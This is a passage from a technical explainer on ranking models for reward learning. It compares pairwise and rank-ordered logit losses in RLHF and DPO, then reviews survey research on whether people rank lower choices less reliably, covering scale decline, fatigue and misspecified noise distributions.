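but an analyst who counts its six pairs as independent will credit it with 6 × 0.5 = 3. For nine responses, the stages add up to 6.17 and the pairs to 18. (Anyone checking this against Zhu and colleagues' formula for the full ranking should halve the result, since the version they print counts every pair of remaining responses twice.)

For nine responses, the pair loss's true information is well below the nominal 18 and slightly below the rank-ordered logit's 6.17. It equals the square of the nominal figure divided by the total variance of the loss's pushes. For four responses, the squared pushes in the table add up to 1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5² = 5, whereas six independent pairs would give 3, the nominal figure. The true information is therefore 3²/5 = 1.8.

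| Responses ranked | Pairs | Information if pairs were independent | True information, pair loss | True information, rank-ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 21 | 10.5 | 3.94 | 4.41 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.0 | 5.40 | 6.17 |

In this case, a developer who splits rankings of four responses into pairs needs about 6% more rankings to match the precision of the rank-ordered logit. For rankings of nine, the figure is 14%. This loss of precision is modest, and it could easily be smaller than the error from using the wrong model of how people rank. Counting the pairs as independent has a much larger effect. It exaggerates the information in the pair loss by a factor of (K+1)/3, or 3.3 for nine responses, so error bars based on that count would be a little over half as wide as they should be.

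### The correlation that InstructGPT's developers noticed

The exaggeration comes from pairs that share a response. If all the rewards are equal, A has a 1/2 chance of beating C. Once we learn that A beat B, the chance rises to 2/3, because A's noise was probably favourable and the same noise counts in both comparisons. Similarly, if a labeler ranking nine responses wrongly thinks A contains an error, they will mark it down against all the others, and that one mistake can add up to eight wrong comparisons to the training data.

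Pairs with no response in common are independent under the model. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses this property to extend its results from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking of *K* responses as K/2 independent comparisons, rounded down, so a ranking of nine gives four. This count is conservative. The four pairs carry information of only 2, less than a third of what the full ranking holds, because overlapping pairs also add information.

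Ouyang and colleagues blamed this correlation for the overfitting they saw when they shuffled the pairs. Keeping each prompt's pairs together stopped the overfitting but did not make the pairs independent. A training batch held up to 2,304 comparisons (64 rankings of nine responses each). With equal rewards and independent features, these would be about as informative as 690 comparisons between fresh pairs of responses.

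The correlation also affects how much weight each ranking should get. By the figures in the table, a ranking of nine gives the pair loss three times as much information as a ranking of four. Adding up all the pairs would give the longer ranking six times the weight, while InstructGPT's averaging gives both the same weight. So the averaging stops long rankings from dominating, as Lambert explains, but it overcorrects, at least in terms of statistical precision. The rank-ordered logit needs no such adjustment, since adding up its stages gives the longer ranking 3.2 times the weight. A developer might still want every prompt to count equally for other reasons, for example to stop the reward model from specializing in the kinds of prompt with the longest lists.

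A more precise reward estimate doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developers collect. Some responses appear too rarely in the data for reliable estimates, and the policy tends to pick those whose estimates are high by chance. The remedy in their example is to lower the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly, and they see InstructGPT's penalty for drifting as serving the same purpose. Changing from split pairs to full rankings would not solve this problem.

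### Whole rankings in DPO and Starling

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that a policy's own probabilities imply a reward. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, write

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π_θ is the policy in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The implied reward is *s*(*y*) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Since adding a constant to every reward changes no probability, that term drops out.

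Most descriptions of DPO use pairs, but the ranking version takes one step. We put *s* in place of the reward in the rank-ordered logit:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -E\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s(y_j)}}\right]$$

Here *y_k* is the response in place *k*. At the start of training, the policy and its reference model are identical, so every *s* is zero. In DPO's first update, the pushes on *s* from a ranking of four responses would therefore be +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08.

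The best-known reward models trained on whole rankings belong to Starling, a family of open chat models from 2023. In *Starling-RM-34B*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe building the larger of Starling's two reward models from an existing chat model, much as InstructGPT's developers built theirs. For the loss, however, they used the full-ranking estimator from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's paper. Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao worked on both projects.

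GPT-4 ranked the responses in the Nectar dataset. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each, or 3.8 million pairs. By the calculation for seven responses, a rank-ordered logit would get about as much information from Nectar as from 1.6 million separate pairs, but only if GPT-4's rankings follow the model. The Starling developers warn that their reward model probably shares GPT-4's preferences, including one for longer responses.

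On a sample of chatbot conversations, the 34-billion-parameter reward model picked the human-preferred response 80.7% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so 76.2% of the time. The developers report no version trained on the same rankings split into pairs, so the scores don't show whether the choice of loss helped.

### A direct comparison on robot tasks

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compares a reward model trained on whole rankings with one trained on rankings split into all their pairs, though for simulated robot arms rather than chatbots. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked three, four or five images of the arm at work by how close the task was to completion. The number of requests to the vision-language model was the same for both reward models. Each reward model was then used to train a policy for the arm.

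They did this for three tasks, with five random seeds for every combination of task, ranking length and loss. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and they scored the final policy on 20 attempts. The table gives the average success rates in per cent, with whole rankings first and split pairs second.

| Task | 3 images | 4 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74 / 83 | 86 / 84 | 81 / 89 |
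| Close a door | 40 / 44 | 48 / 52 | 54 / 47 |
| Press a button | 22 / 36 | 41 / 45 | 26 / 7 |

The only difference that stands out is on the button-pressing task with five images, where whole rankings led split pairs by 26% to 7% (p = 0.045, or 0.405 after correcting for the number of comparisons). Katkuri and colleagues treat this as evidence that keeping the ranking whole can help, but they urge caution. The rest of the table offers little support for that view, since split pairs had the higher average in six of the other eight comparisons. Split pairs were also slightly ahead, by 55% to 49%, when the researchers cut the feedback on the drawer task to a single ranking of three images per round.

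An experiment of this size had little chance of detecting the advantage the theory predicts. In the equal-reward case, splitting a ranking into pairs should lose about 4% of the information in a ranking of three and 8% in a ranking of five, but the standard errors on the success rates were as high as 22 percentage points. On the drawer task with one ranking per round, each loss produced at least one policy that never succeeded and others that succeeded at least 80% of the time, with only the seed differing between them. Measuring how accurately each reward model ordered new images would probably have been a more sensitive test than measuring how often the policies succeeded.

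These results make it unlikely that whole rankings have a large general advantage, and Katkuri and colleagues cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which split pairs did better in practice. Because the efficiency loss is so small, a developer choosing between the two has more reason to worry about whether labelers rank their third and fourth choices as carefully as their first.

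## Do people rank their lower choices less reliably?

People usually rank their lower choices less reliably, as far as a rank-ordered logit can detect. Since 1982, researchers have found noisier lower ranks in surveys about mobile phones, buses and games consoles. But they have reported several different changes as lower reliability, and an analyst needs to know which one has occurred.

A commuter ranking nine bus services may weigh fares against punctuality in the same way throughout the list but apply those weights less consistently towards the bottom. All the estimated coefficients then shrink by the same fraction, which is a fall in *scale*. Or the commuter may judge the poor services by different standards, for example by ignoring cleanliness once the fare is too high. That is a change in *relative weights*, and some coefficients will shrink more than others or even grow. Another possible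 cause is *fatigue*, which makes answers noisier as an interview goes on, even if every question asks only for a first choice.

An analyst can correct for a fall in scale with one extra number per stage. No rescaling will fix a change in relative weights.

### When is it safe to add another rank?

Chapman and Staelin recognised that extra ranks make the estimates more precise, but that if people pick their fifth favourite almost at random, including that choice pulls the estimates towards zero. Chapman and Staelin therefore proposed using only the first few ranks and deciding how many with a pooling test, which checks whether different ranks imply the same coefficients.

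To test whether people use the same coefficients at both stages, the analyst fits one logit model to stage 1 and another to stage 2, then adds up the two log-likelihoods. (The log-likelihood is the loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better.) The analyst then fits both stages together with a single set of coefficients and checks how far the log-likelihood drops, since the joint fit can't be better than the two separate ones. If the model has six coefficients and people use the same ones at both stages, the drop will exceed 6.3 only about one time in 20. A bigger drop is therefore a reason to stop at stage 1. Otherwise, the analyst pools the two stages and tries adding stage 3.

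Like the Hausman test, this one can miss real differences in a small sample. If the data fail it, the cause could be a change in scale or in relative weights, and the analyst has to look at the coefficients to find out which. According to Allison and Christakis, Chapman and Staelin observed that as choices become more random, the values of all the items should move towards zero.

### Eight mobile phones

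Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, analysed a survey in which people ranked eight alternatives for a mobile phone. They fitted the rank-ordered logit to the first choices, then to progressively more of each ranking. The coefficients shrank as they used more ranks, an effect known as *attenuation*.

Hausman and Ruud developed tests of whether the top and bottom of a ranking are consistent, and a version of the model that lets the amount of noise differ at lower ranks. They concluded that people ranked their top choices more carefully, and suggested that analysts use only the first few. They gave no general rule for how many, because that depended on the product and the number of alternatives.

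Adding ranks one at a time understates how quickly the noise grows, because an estimate from the first five ranks still includes all the first choices. If that estimate is a third smaller than the one from first choices alone, the fifth choice by itself must be noisier than the one-third drop implies.

### Nine cards on a metre stick

Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, measured the scale of each stage separately. Their data came from home interviews with about 300 Stockholm bus commuters. Each commuter did three ranking tasks in random order, one about the service (fares, punctuality, changes of bus and travel time), one about facilities at the stop, and one about the vehicle.

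In each task, the commuter ranked nine cards that described hypothetical options. The interviewer put a card with the best possible features at one end of a metre stick and a card with the worst at the other, and the commuter arranged the nine cards in between. The cards stayed in view, so the commuter didn't have to remember the options already placed.

Bradley and Daly split each ranking into eight stages. They assumed the relative weights were the same at every stage and estimated how the scale changed, fixing the first stage's scale at 1.

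| Stage | Service | Stop facilities | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

All 21 scale estimates for the later stages are significantly below 1. Much of the drop comes early. In the vehicle task, the scale has almost halved by the second choice. Adding the seven scale estimates to each task's model raised the log-likelihood by 88, 69 and 117, compared with about 3.5 expected by chance. These tests probably overstate the precision because they treat one person's eight choices as independent, but the gains are large enough to leave little doubt that something changes down the ranking.

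To check whether their method was creating the decline, Bradley and Daly generated artificial rankings with the same noise at every stage and analysed them in the same way. The scales came out between 0.91 and 1.33, none of them significantly different from 1, and the log-likelihood rose by only 2, 3 and 6. So the method doesn't produce a decline by itself. However, the artificial rankings had Gumbel noise, so the check can't rule out that real people's noise follows another distribution, which would make their lower choices look less reliable in a logit model.

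### Shorter lists

Rankings of four and six items show much the same decline as the nine-card ranking. Nair, Bhat and colleagues (2019), in *On the use of probit based models for ranking data analysis*, reanalysed two older surveys. In one, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. The estimates in the paper's *Online supplement* imply scales of 0.64, 0.66, 0.33 and 0.25 for stages 2 to 5. The margins of error are wide because the sample was so small, and letting the scale vary gave only a marginally significant improvement in fit (p = 0.075).

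In the other, more informative survey, from Hong Kong in 2002, operators of public light buses ranked four hypothetical vehicles that differed in fuel, price, range, number of seats and several other features. Across 903 rankings, the scale fell to 0.48 at the second stage and 0.18 at the third (95% confidence interval roughly 0.10 to 0.33). It fell even though the respondents ran buses for a living and ranked only four options, the same number as in InstructGPT's shortest rankings. The declines in both surveys are smaller if the analyst assumes normal noise, and the one for gaming platforms is then no longer significant.

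### Different priorities further down

A fall in scale explained only part of the difference Bradley and Daly found between stages. When they fitted separate coefficients for each stage, which let the relative weights change too, the log-likelihood rose by a further 175, 108 and 180 in the three tasks. This took a few dozen extra parameters per task, but the same parameters raised the log-likelihood by only 15, 11 and 22 on the artificial rankings. Letting the scale vary accounts for between a third and two-fifths of the total improvement over a model with no differences between stages.

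The difference can change practical conclusions. If one scale covers all eight stages, a 20% fare increase lowers a bus's value by 0.58, and keeping the bus clean inside and out raises it by 0.39, so commuters seem unwilling to pay 20% more for a clean bus. With a separate scale for each stage, the estimates depend more on the top choices, and the two figures become 2.15 and 2.92, which suggests that commuters would pay. The second comparison has a wide margin of error, but a transport company that relied on the first could easily have decided against hiring more cleaners. Signs showing the bus's destination had a clear effect in the single-scale model but no significant effect in the other.

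Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi had already found something similar in *Analysis of the reliability of preference ranking data* (1992). Bradley and Daly cite the paper for finding significant differences in coefficients between ranks. Yan and Yoo add that in this study, and in a 2000 study by Layton, some alternative-specific constants grew as lower ranks were included, while the other coefficients shrank. Such a constant is a fixed bonus for one alternative, such as a preference for trains regardless of their price or speed. Extra noise alone would shrink all the coefficients, including the constants. Ben-Akiva and colleagues allowed for the possibility that people decide differently as they move down the list.

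Priorities can also shift between early and late ranks with hardly any increase in noise. Allison and Christakis analysed a survey in which 413 doctors ranked eight life-support therapies, such as dialysis and tube feeding, by how likely they would be to withdraw them. They tested whether the first four ranks differed from the later ones and found a clear difference (test statistic 74.3, 7 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001). But the therapies' estimated values were almost as far apart in the later ranks as in the early ones. Their standard deviation fell by about 5%, from 0.810 to 0.767, which Allison and Christakis considered too small a change to support any firm conclusion.

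In the later ranks, the therapies that doctors were most willing to withdraw lost some of their lead over antibiotics, the reference item, while those they were least willing to withdraw stayed where they were or fell further behind. Carelessness doesn't explain this pattern well. Allison and Christakis say the simplest explanation is that antibiotics moved up. They also show that differences between doctors could make values appear to change between early and late ranks even if no individual doctor's values did.

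The questionnaire may have reduced the noise by allowing ties. Its instructions were to give the same number to therapies that deserved the same rank, and 203 of the 413 doctors did so at least once. A doctor who had no preference between two therapies didn't have to invent an order. The Stockholm commuters had to put their nine cards in a strict order. InstructGPT's interface encouraged ties, so its labelers' task was more like the doctors' in this respect, but nobody has compared rankings with and without ties to see how much difference this makes.

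### Getting tired

Bradley and Daly used a survey for the Dutch Railways to study fatigue separately from rank. About 240 travellers chose between pairs of train services that differed in fare, journey time, number of changes and comfort. Each traveller judged 10 to 16 pairs, which a computer presented in random order after an easy warm-up question.

The scale, set to 1 for the second and third choices, was 0.76 for the next two, fell steadily to 0.57 for the tenth and eleventh, and then dropped to 0.33 for the twelfth and thirteenth. Bradley and Daly concluded that surveys of this kind should stop at about ten pairs.

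The relative weights, by contrast, hardly changed. Travellers valued an hour of journey time at 11.60 guilders in the model with a constant scale and at 11.24 in the model that allowed for fatigue. Giving each position in the sequence its own coefficients raised the log-likelihood by 33 for 45 extra parameters. Bradley and Daly call this insignificant, which is a little too strong, since the standard test gives p ≈ 0.02. Still, the gain per parameter is at most a fifth of what they found in the rankings.

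Random order probably explains much of this stability. Expensive trains were as likely to appear early as late, so tiredness affected all the attributes about equally. Researchers can't randomize ranks in the same way, because commuters put cards at the bottom of their lists for high fares or poor punctuality. Extra noise at the bottom therefore mainly affects comparisons between bad options.

The fatigue result also has a weakness, because the later questions may have been harder. The computer stopped when it could work out a traveller's full order of nine services, and it could hardly have done so within 16 questions without skipping pairs whose answers it could infer. The later questions would then have been mostly about services that the traveller found hard to choose between, and the answers would look noisy even if the traveller wasn't tired. Bradley and Daly's check wouldn't have revealed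 this, because it simulated new answers to the same pairs.

Fatigue seems to explain only part of the decline within rankings. People who rank from the top down do reach the bottom last, and could be tired by then. But the scale in the train survey was still 0.66 at the eighth and ninth choices, compared with 0.19 to 0.24 at stage 8 of the bus rankings. This comparison is rough because the people and the tasks were different. Boredom with a long interview can't explain the decline, because the three bus tasks came in random order and each began with a fresh first choice.

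### Is last place clearer than the middle?

Many people know which dish on a menu they would never order, but not which is their fifth favourite. If rankings worked this way, they would be noisiest in the middle and less noisy at the top and bottom.

The bus data provide a little support. In the service task, the scale rises from 0.22 at stage 6 to 0.43 at stage 7, a bigger change than one would expect from the margins of error, but then drops back to 0.24 at the final stage. In the vehicle task, the scale is also lowest at stage 6, but it rises only slightly afterwards. In the stop facilities task, the last stage is the noisiest. In every task, the final choice is far less reliable than the first.

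The data in Schechter's *The Apple and Your Eye* (2009) seem at first to fit the menu story much better. At an open day at Berkeley, 135 people looked at five varieties of apple and ranked them by how good they expected them to taste. They then put on blindfolds, ate a piece of each and ranked them again. For each place in the ranking, the table shows the share of people who put the most popular apple for that place there. If people ranked at random, each share would be about 20%.

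| Place | By appearance | By taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 30% |
| 2 | 27% | 24% |
| 3 | 31% | 27% |
| 4 | 27% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 31% |

When people ranked the apples by appearance, they agreed most about the worst one, the Red Delicious, and least about second and fourth place. But agreement between people is different from one person's consistency. A rank-ordered logit can produce more agreement at the bottom even with constant noise. In the earlier example with four responses, D comes last more often than A comes first. After the participants tasted the apples, most of the agreement about last place disappeared, so it seems to have depended on one apple that looked particularly unappealing.

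Nair and colleagues checked how well each of their models predicted the item that people ranked last in surveys of gaming platforms and buses. In both surveys, the models with extra noise at lower ranks predicted it less well than the models without it, although the extra noise improved the logit model's overall fit. They attribute the worse predictions to the larger noise itself, which makes predictions about the bottom of the ranking less definite. The result may also mean that people are surer about their least favourite item than about the order just above it, as the menu story suggests. A better test would be to have the same people rank the same items twice and count how often the item in each place changed.

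Most of these surveys used hypothetical products, which could also have made people less careful. Schechter expected real apples to reduce the problem, and cited a 2008 study by Caparrós and colleagues in which the first choices from rankings gave much the same results as a survey that asked for only one choice. If that holds generally, asking for a full ranking doesn't make people's first choices less reliable, and any decline starts with the second choice.

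### The decline in one set of rankings

The bus service task, with 302 commuters, shows how this affects the estimates. The table shows Bradley and Daly's first-stage coefficients multiplied by the scale of each stage. This assumes that the relative weights stay the same, so the coefficients all shrink in proportion. The last column converts the coefficient for a direct journey into the probability that a commuter prefers a direct service to an otherwise identical one that requires a change of bus.

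| Stage | Fare 20% higher | Less punctual | Direct journey | Chance of preferring the direct service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.43 | −1.72 | 1.52 | 82% |
| 2 | −1.03 | −1.25 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 3 | −1.00 | −1.21 | 1.07 | 74% |
| 4 | −1.13 | −1.36 | 1.21 | 77% |
| 5 | −0.67 | −0.81 | 0.72 | 67% |
| 6 | −0.31 | −0.37 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 7 | −0.61 | −0.74 | 0.66 | 66% |
| 8 | −0.34 | −0.41 | 0.37 | 59% |
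| All eight, with one scale | −0.95 | −0.94 | 0.56 | 64% |

By the sixth stage, the commuters' choices are only slightly better than chance on a feature that matters a great deal to them at the first stage. An ordinary rank-ordered logit fitted to the full rankings gives the estimate in the bottom row, which would predict that 64% of commuters prefer the direct service, compared with 82% at the first stage.

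The coefficients in the bottom row are smaller than those in the top row by different fractions, whereas a change in noise alone would shrink them all by roughly the same fraction. The coefficient for a higher fare is 67% of its first-stage size, but the one for a direct journey is only 37%. The coefficient for a 20% shorter journey, which the table leaves out, is 81%. In the ordinary model, avoiding a change of bus is therefore worth about the same as that shorter journey, but in the model with separate scales it is worth 2.3 times as much.

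## Is the extra noise in the people or in the model?

By the eighth stage, the scale of the Stockholm commuters' choices had fallen to a quarter or less of its starting value. Perhaps they had stopped trying, since ordering nine bus services takes effort, and people may know little about the options they would never use or not care how they order them. Yan and Yoo note that most researchers have interpreted shrinking coefficients this way and concluded that the lower ranks are unreliable.

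The rank-ordered logit assumes Gumbel noise. If the noise has a different shape, the coefficients can shrink at the lower ranks even though everyone ranks with perfect consistency. In that case the lower ranks contain good information, and the analyst should replace the model instead of discarding the data.

### How consistent people can look careless

Yan and Yoo's main example has three items with true values of 2.221, 1.111 and 0. Each person draws one noise term per item, adds it to the item's value and ranks the items by their totals without error. The noise is normal, with the same variance as the logit's Gumbel noise, so an analyst who fits a logit is wrong only about the shape of the noise.

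With a very large sample, a logit fitted to first choices alone gives the top two items values of 2.326 and 1.304, with the third fixed at 0. Fitting the full rankings gives 1.974 and 0.952, which are 15% and 27% lower. In a real survey, this drop would look like a noisier second choice.

The cause is visible in the rankings. Item 2 comes first in 24.7% of rankings and item 3 in 6.7%, so the odds between them are 3.7 to 1. Under the rank-ordered logit, the odds between them for second place should be the same when item 1 comes first. But the order 1-2-3 has a probability of 48.3% and the order 1-3-2 has 20.3%, so the odds are only 2.4 to 1. The odds shrink in the same way for the other two pairs.

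| Pair | Odds from first choices | Odds at the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 against item 2 | 2.8 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Item 1 against item 3 | 10.2 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 |
| Item 2 against item 3 | 3.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

All three gaps shrink by a third to two-fifths on the logit's log scale. An analyst could easily mistake this for a fall in scale.

To see why the odds move, suppose that the higher of items 2 and 3 has a total utility of *x*. Write *F* for the chance that the noise falls below a given value, and *f* for its density. The odds that the higher item is item 2 are then

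$$\frac{f(x-V_2)\,F(x-V_3)}{f(x-V_3)\,F(x-V_2)}$$

With Gumbel noise, this simplifies to e^(V₂ − V₃), or 3.0, whatever the value of *x*. With normal noise, it falls from about 5.5 when *x* is 3 to 3.3 when *x* is 2 and 1.8 when *x* is 0. The normal distribution has a thinner right tail, so a weak item hardly ever gets a large enough boost to reach a very high total. The better item therefore has a bigger advantage at high totals, and a person's first choice always has a higher total than their second. Lower in the ranking, the odds are closer to even, although the person is ranking just as carefully.

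The logit fitted to first choices predicts those choices correctly, even though its coefficients are wrong. The logit fitted to full rankings gives item 3 a 9.3% chance of coming first, when the true figure is 6.7%. So someone who was limited to a logit and wanted only to predict people's favourites would do better to ignore the second choices, even though those choices are perfectly reliable.

Uniform noise, which has no tails, produces much the same shrinkage. Measured relative to item 3, the values of items 1 and 2 fall from 2.213 and 1.273 with first choices to 1.845 and 0.882 with full rankings. Measured relative to item 2, however, item 1's lead grows slightly, from 0.940 to 0.963, while item 3's deficit shrinks from 1.273 to 0.882. Assuming the wrong noise distribution could therefore explain why some alternative-specific constants grew in earlier surveys, which extra noise alone could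 not.

### How large is the effect in realistic samples?

Yan and Yoo then simulated 10,000 samples for each of several tasks and noise distributions. One task used the attributes from a real survey about electricity contracts, with coefficients estimated from its respondents' choices and simulated noise in place of the real noise. For each sample, they ran Chapman and Staelin's pooling test and estimated how the scale changed between stages. If the logit is right, the scale should stay at 1 and about 5% of samples should fail the test.

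| Task | Noise | Average scale after stage 1 | Samples that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 items, 500 people | Gumbel | 1.01 | 5% |
| 3 items, 500 people | Normal | 0.67 | 78% |
| 5 items, 500 people | Normal | 0.82, 0.71, 0.63 | 95% |
| 4 electricity contracts, 1,195 rankings | Normal | 0.75, 0.59 | 99% |
| 4 electricity contracts, 1,195 rankings | Two-humped | 0.48, 0.37 | 100% |

The simulated people never tire or lose interest, so the test can't reliably identify carelessness. Yan and Yoo suggest using it to test independence from irrelevant alternatives instead.

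The simulations show that assuming the wrong noise distribution can cause attenuation, but not that it did so in any real survey. The declines in real surveys are often steeper than in the simulations. When the Hong Kong bus operators ranked four vehicles, the scale fell to 0.48 and then 0.18, while in the simulation with four contracts and normal noise it fell only to 0.59. Even the two-humped distribution, which Yan and Yoo included as an extreme case, didn't push it below 0.37. This comparison is rough, because they also found that the effect gets weaker as the items' values grow relative to the noise. Fitting a model with normal noise to the Hong Kong rankings would be a better test.

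### Replacing the logit with a probit

Nair and colleagues did exactly that. Their rank-ordered probit assumes normal noise and calculates the probability that all the totals fall in the observed order:

$$P(U_{r_1} > U_{r_2} > \dots > U_{r_K})$$

This takes account of what the earlier choices reveal about the noise on the remaining items. But the probability is an integral over K−1 dimensions with no simple formula. Until about a decade earlier it was slow to compute, which helps explain why few researchers had used the model.

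The logit and probit models were first tested on simulated rankings of eight items. When the noise was normal, uniform or logistic, the logit's coefficients shrank as more ranks were added, while the probit's were much more stable. The extra ranks also made the logit worse at predicting first choices in new data. With Gumbel noise, the logit's coefficients were stable and the probit's grew. Choosing the wrong noise distribution can therefore make lower ranks look either more or less reliable than they are.

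The probit fitted better in both real surveys. The table gives the log-likelihoods (closer to zero is better). "With scales" means the noise can differ between stages.

| Survey | Logit | Logit with scales | Probit | Probit with scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming platforms, 91 students | −517.4 | −513.1 | −507.3 | −506.4 |
| Light buses, 903 rankings | −2489.5 | −2419.9 | −2416.7 | −2402.5 |

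The plain probit has no more parameters than the plain logit, yet it fits both surveys better than a logit that allows for noisier lower ranks.

For the gaming platforms, Nair and colleagues conclude that the attenuation came from the logit and not from unreliable rankings, but 91 students are too few to support such a firm conclusion. In the probit, the scales at stages 2 to 5 are 0.91, 1.16, 0.75 and 0.68, and letting them vary hardly improves the fit (p = 0.76). However, the standard errors in the online supplement imply a 95% interval of 0.17 to 2.7 for the last stage, so the students' final choices could have been far noisier than their first ones, or less noisy.

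The bus survey is large enough to be more informative, and some of the decline remains under the probit. The scales are 0.80 at the second stage and 0.43 at the third, with a 95% interval for the third of about 0.27 to 0.69. Letting the scale vary raises the log-likelihood by 70 in the logit but by only 14 in the probit, so about four-fifths of the apparent evidence for noisier lower ranks disappears. The remaining gain is still highly significant. Nair and colleagues accept that the operators' lower ranks may have been somewhat less reliable, but argue that the logit greatly exaggerates the problem. Bradley and Daly fitted only logits to the Stockholm rankings, so they probably exaggerated the decline there too.

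### When people want different things

Differences in taste between operators, rather than carelessness, might explain the remaining decline in the bus survey. Nair and colleagues' probit gives every operator the same coefficients, but a firm with steep routes may care more about horsepower than one with flat routes. Differences that the model leaves out become part of the noise. As Yan and Yoo point out, the noise can then be correlated between items and larger for some items than others, which violates the logit's assumptions.

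The effect can be large. Suppose 660 labelers rank three responses, A, B and C, and A contains a joke. Half love the joke and give A a weight of 9, and the other half are indifferent and give it 1. Everyone gives B and C a weight of 1. Each labeler follows a rank-ordered logit exactly, with the same noise at both stages.

Of the 330 fans, 270 put A first, 30 put B first and 30 put C first. The other labelers split evenly, 110 for each response. In total, A comes first 380 times and B 140 times, which gives odds of 2.7 to 1. The 140 labelers who put B first still have to choose between A and C. Only 30 of them are fans, and 27 of those fans choose A. The other 110 split evenly, so A beats C by 82 to 58, or 1.4 to 1.

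An analyst who assumes that everyone has the same taste will conclude that the second choice has about a third of the first one's scale. What has actually changed is who is choosing. Most of A's fans have already placed it, so they have no say in whether it comes second. (Medical statisticians have a similar problem when the frailest patients die early and leave a hardier group behind.)

Differences in taste don't always have this effect. If two responses had jokes and two didn't, the fans would tend to pick one joke and then the other. The estimated odds in favour of a joke would rise from 2.3:1 at the first stage to 2.8:1 at the second. So whether a feature seems to matter more or less further down the list depends partly on how many items have it. This could explain some of the changes in relative weights that researchers have found.

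### Estimating preferences without knowing the shape of the noise

Analysts who don't know the noise distribution can try to estimate the coefficients without assuming one. Yan and Yoo (2019), in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data*, propose a "generalized maximum score" estimator. For each candidate set of coefficients, it calculates each item's value and counts the pairs that people ranked in the order of those values. It then selects the coefficients with the highest count.

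With full rankings, the main requirement is that the noise is equally likely to favour either item in a pair. This holds for the logit and the probit. It also holds if some items are noisier than others, or if tastes vary between people but are centred on the coefficients the analyst wants to estimate.

To test the estimator, Yan and Yoo simulated 500 people who ranked four items. The two main attributes were equally important on average, so the ratio of their coefficients should be 1. The table shows the average estimate from full rankings. The "mixed logit" is a rank-ordered logit that lets coefficients vary between people.

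| Simulated people | Logit | Probit | Mixed logit | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise, same tastes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Noise differs between items, same tastes | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gumbel noise, different tastes | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Noise differs between items, different tastes | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 1.01 |

This probit does no better than the logit when people's tastes differ or some items are noisier than others, even though it lets the noise be correlated between items. Nair and colleagues' advice to switch to a probit therefore deals with only one of the possible problems.

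In the second row, the logit's estimate falls from 0.80 with first choices to 0.65 with two ranks and 0.54 with three, again without any carelessness. In the third row it hardly changes, from 0.70 to 0.72. Differences in taste may still cause attenuation, because a ratio stays the same if both coefficients shrink by the same proportion.

The maximum score estimator works less well with first choices alone than with full rankings. In the second row it would give 1.22, because an item with very variable noise can come first surprisingly often even if it usually loses to each of the others. A full ranking shows the order of every pair, so the estimator can detect this. Researchers have usually trusted first choices over full rankings when the two disagree, but full rankings are safer with this method.

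The maximum score estimator is robust in this way, but halving its error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a logit. It also needs one attribute that varies continuously over a wide range. When the logit was correct, the maximum score estimator's typical error was 0.19, against 0.07 for the logit. A smoothed version needs less data, but in these simulations its 95% confidence intervals for the ratio contained the true value only about 90% of the time.

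The estimator also can't settle the dispute about noise, because it fixes the size of one coefficient at 1 and estimates the others relative to it. It can show that commuters care twice as much about fares as about punctuality, but not whether their choices become less consistent further down the list. Hausman and Ruud's earlier robust estimator, which gave fairly stable results across ranks, also recovers only ratios. As Yan and Yoo say, a proper test would need a method that is equally robust however many ranks the analyst uses, and they leave that for future research.

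### An experiment that could separate the causes

A well-designed experiment could avoid the need for such a method. In Yan and Yoo's example with normal noise, item 2 ranks above item 3 in 73% of rankings. If people saw only those two items, they would also choose item 2 in 73% of cases, because the same two totals decide the result. This is true for any noise distribution and any mixture of tastes, provided that the other items don't affect how people value these two.

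Researchers could take two responses, B and C, and randomly divide labelers into three groups. The first group would compare B and C directly, the second would rank them alongside three much better responses, and the third would rank them alongside three much worse ones. If labelers rank the whole list carefully, about the same share should prefer B in every group. If they are careless at the bottom, the share should be closer to 50% in the second group, where B and C usually take the last two places. The researchers would only have to count how many labelers prefer B, so an incorrect noise model couldn't mislead them.

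The other responses in the ranking might still change how people judge B and C. For example, three excellent responses could make a small difference between two poor ones seem trivial. To check, the same labelers could rank the same responses again a few weeks later. Stable differences in taste would appear in both rankings, but an order someone chose at random would often change. Response times would also help, although a fast final choice might only mean that fewer responses were left to compare. Neither Yan and Yoo nor Nair and colleagues had repeated rankings or response times.

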